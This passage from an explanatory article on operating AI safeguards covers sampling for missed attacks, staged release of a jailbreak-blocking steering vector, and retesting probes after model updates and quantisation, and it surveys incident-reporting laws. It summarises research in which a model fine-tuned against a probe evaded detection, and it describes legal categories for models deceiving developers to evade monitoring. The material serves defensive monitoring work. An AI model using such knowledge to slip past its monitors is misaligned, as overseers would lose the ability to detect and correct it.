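Nobody complains about an attack that succeeds, so the operator has to look for misses itself. Random sampling is a poor way to find them. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the probe caught 90 of 100 attacks, leaving 10 among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would find 0.1 attacks on average. If they found none, they would learn almost nothing about recall, by the rule of three.

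Reviewers will find more if they focus on conversations that scored just below the threshold, accounts with earlier flags, and cases that a different kind of detector picks out. If the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain half of the missed attacks, reading them all would uncover five. The operator should also keep a small random sample, because the attacks that best evade a probe get low scores. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator also has to weight each case by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

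### Staged release and stop rules

The plan below continues the invented example of a steering vector meant to block jailbreaks about explosives, on a service that receives a million prompts and about 200 jailbreak attempts a day. The limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Users steered | What it can reveal | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and silent running | None | Changes in single answers | Wrong refusals rise by more than 0.5 percentage points |
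| One week | 1% | Common side effects and software faults | The same limit is exceeded, or steering causes a confirmed dangerous answer |
| Two weeks | 10% | Whether the defence works on real attacks | More than 10% of attempts succeed, the rate expected from a stricter system prompt |
| Full release | Everyone, or all but a small comparison group | Rare harms and loss of effect over time | Any earlier limit is exceeded, or the model changes |

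Starting with a 1% stage limits damage, but that stage would include only about 14 jailbreak attempts in a week, too few to show whether the defence works or to justify a full launch. The 10% stage would include about 280. If 5% of those succeed, the operator should see about 14 successes, compared with 28 if the defence is no better than the prompt.

The operator has to put these limits in writing before the first stage, along with the intended use. The operator also needs to adjust the significance level for repeated checks. If a team tests each day's data separately at the 5% level for 30 days, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm even if steering does nothing. Testing at about the 0.17% level each day keeps the overall chance near 5%. A confirmed case of severe harm should stop the release regardless of the test results.

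Stopping can be dangerous too. According to the fenfluramine label, doctors should reduce the dose gradually because sudden withdrawal can bring on more seizures. Turning off a jailbreak defence exposes the public to the attacks it was blocking, so each stop rule should include a fallback. Here the fallback would be the stricter system prompt, which the operator should keep tested and ready.

### Retesting after the model changes

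A probe measures particular directions in a model's activations, and further training can move those directions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to lower its score on a probe. When they left the probe unchanged, the activations shifted across its decision boundary and the probe no longer detected them. When they kept updating the probe or retrained it from scratch, it ended up pointing as much as 90 degrees away from the original.

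Most updates don't train against the probe, so they may do less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes carried over even though the models' internal directions had rotated. Operators needn't assume that every update ruins a probe, but they can't tell which ones do without testing.

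*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides a useful design for such a test. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and used them to score fresh activations from up to twelve updated versions of each model. The updates included fine-tuning for safety and privacy, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Engineers often treat quantisation as routine, so a safety team may not hear about it.

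The test has to cover the threshold as well as the ranking. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about failures of the threshold at which a probe runs, called its operating point. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and attacks score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 95% of attacks. If an update lowers every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but recall falls to 75%. The false positive rate also falls, to about 0.04%, so the operator sees fewer alarms and may think the update improved the probe.

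Steering vectors also need retesting after further training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during later stages of training. A vector with the same label could therefore lose its effect or gain a new side effect.

A sensible routine is to keep a fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, run it before releasing each update, and compare the results with those from the last version. If the probe still ranks the prompts the same way but its scores have shifted, the operator can set a new threshold using fresh traffic. If the ranking has changed, the operator should retrain the probe. After a change to a steering vector or the model it is applied to, the operator should measure the response curve again, repeat the search for side effects, and then release to a small share of users first. The same checks should follow a change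 to the system prompt, because it changes the activations even though the model stays the same.

### What the law requires operators to report

AI incident-reporting laws mostly cover the developers of very large models. A company that adds a public SAE to someone else's open model will often have no duty to report under them.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

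- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights. Even if no one is injured, they must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

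New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits could uncover a safeguard's side effects that never become reportable incidents.

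None of these laws has a separate category for side effects of safeguards, so whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm. Suppose a steering vector causes a model to give wrong advice about combining medicines, and one patient dies. A provider covered by the EU law would probably have to report this, because the law includes indirect causes. Under California's law, one death from bad advice would normally be too small an incident to report. California's deception category might apply if a model learned to deceive its developer and evade a probe, but not if the probe stopped working after an update.

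Thousands of wrong refusals would generally not have to be reported anywhere. A possible exception is when a safeguard refuses one ethnic or religious group far more often than others, because that could breach EU discrimination law.

The FDA's system, by contrast, collects reports of suspected side effects in individual patients. The FDA knew of only 33 cases of valve disease in people who had taken the diet drugs when it issued its 1997 advisory asking doctors to report any others. An AI operator that wants such early warnings has to collect reports of minor failures itself and share them with other operators that use the same tool.
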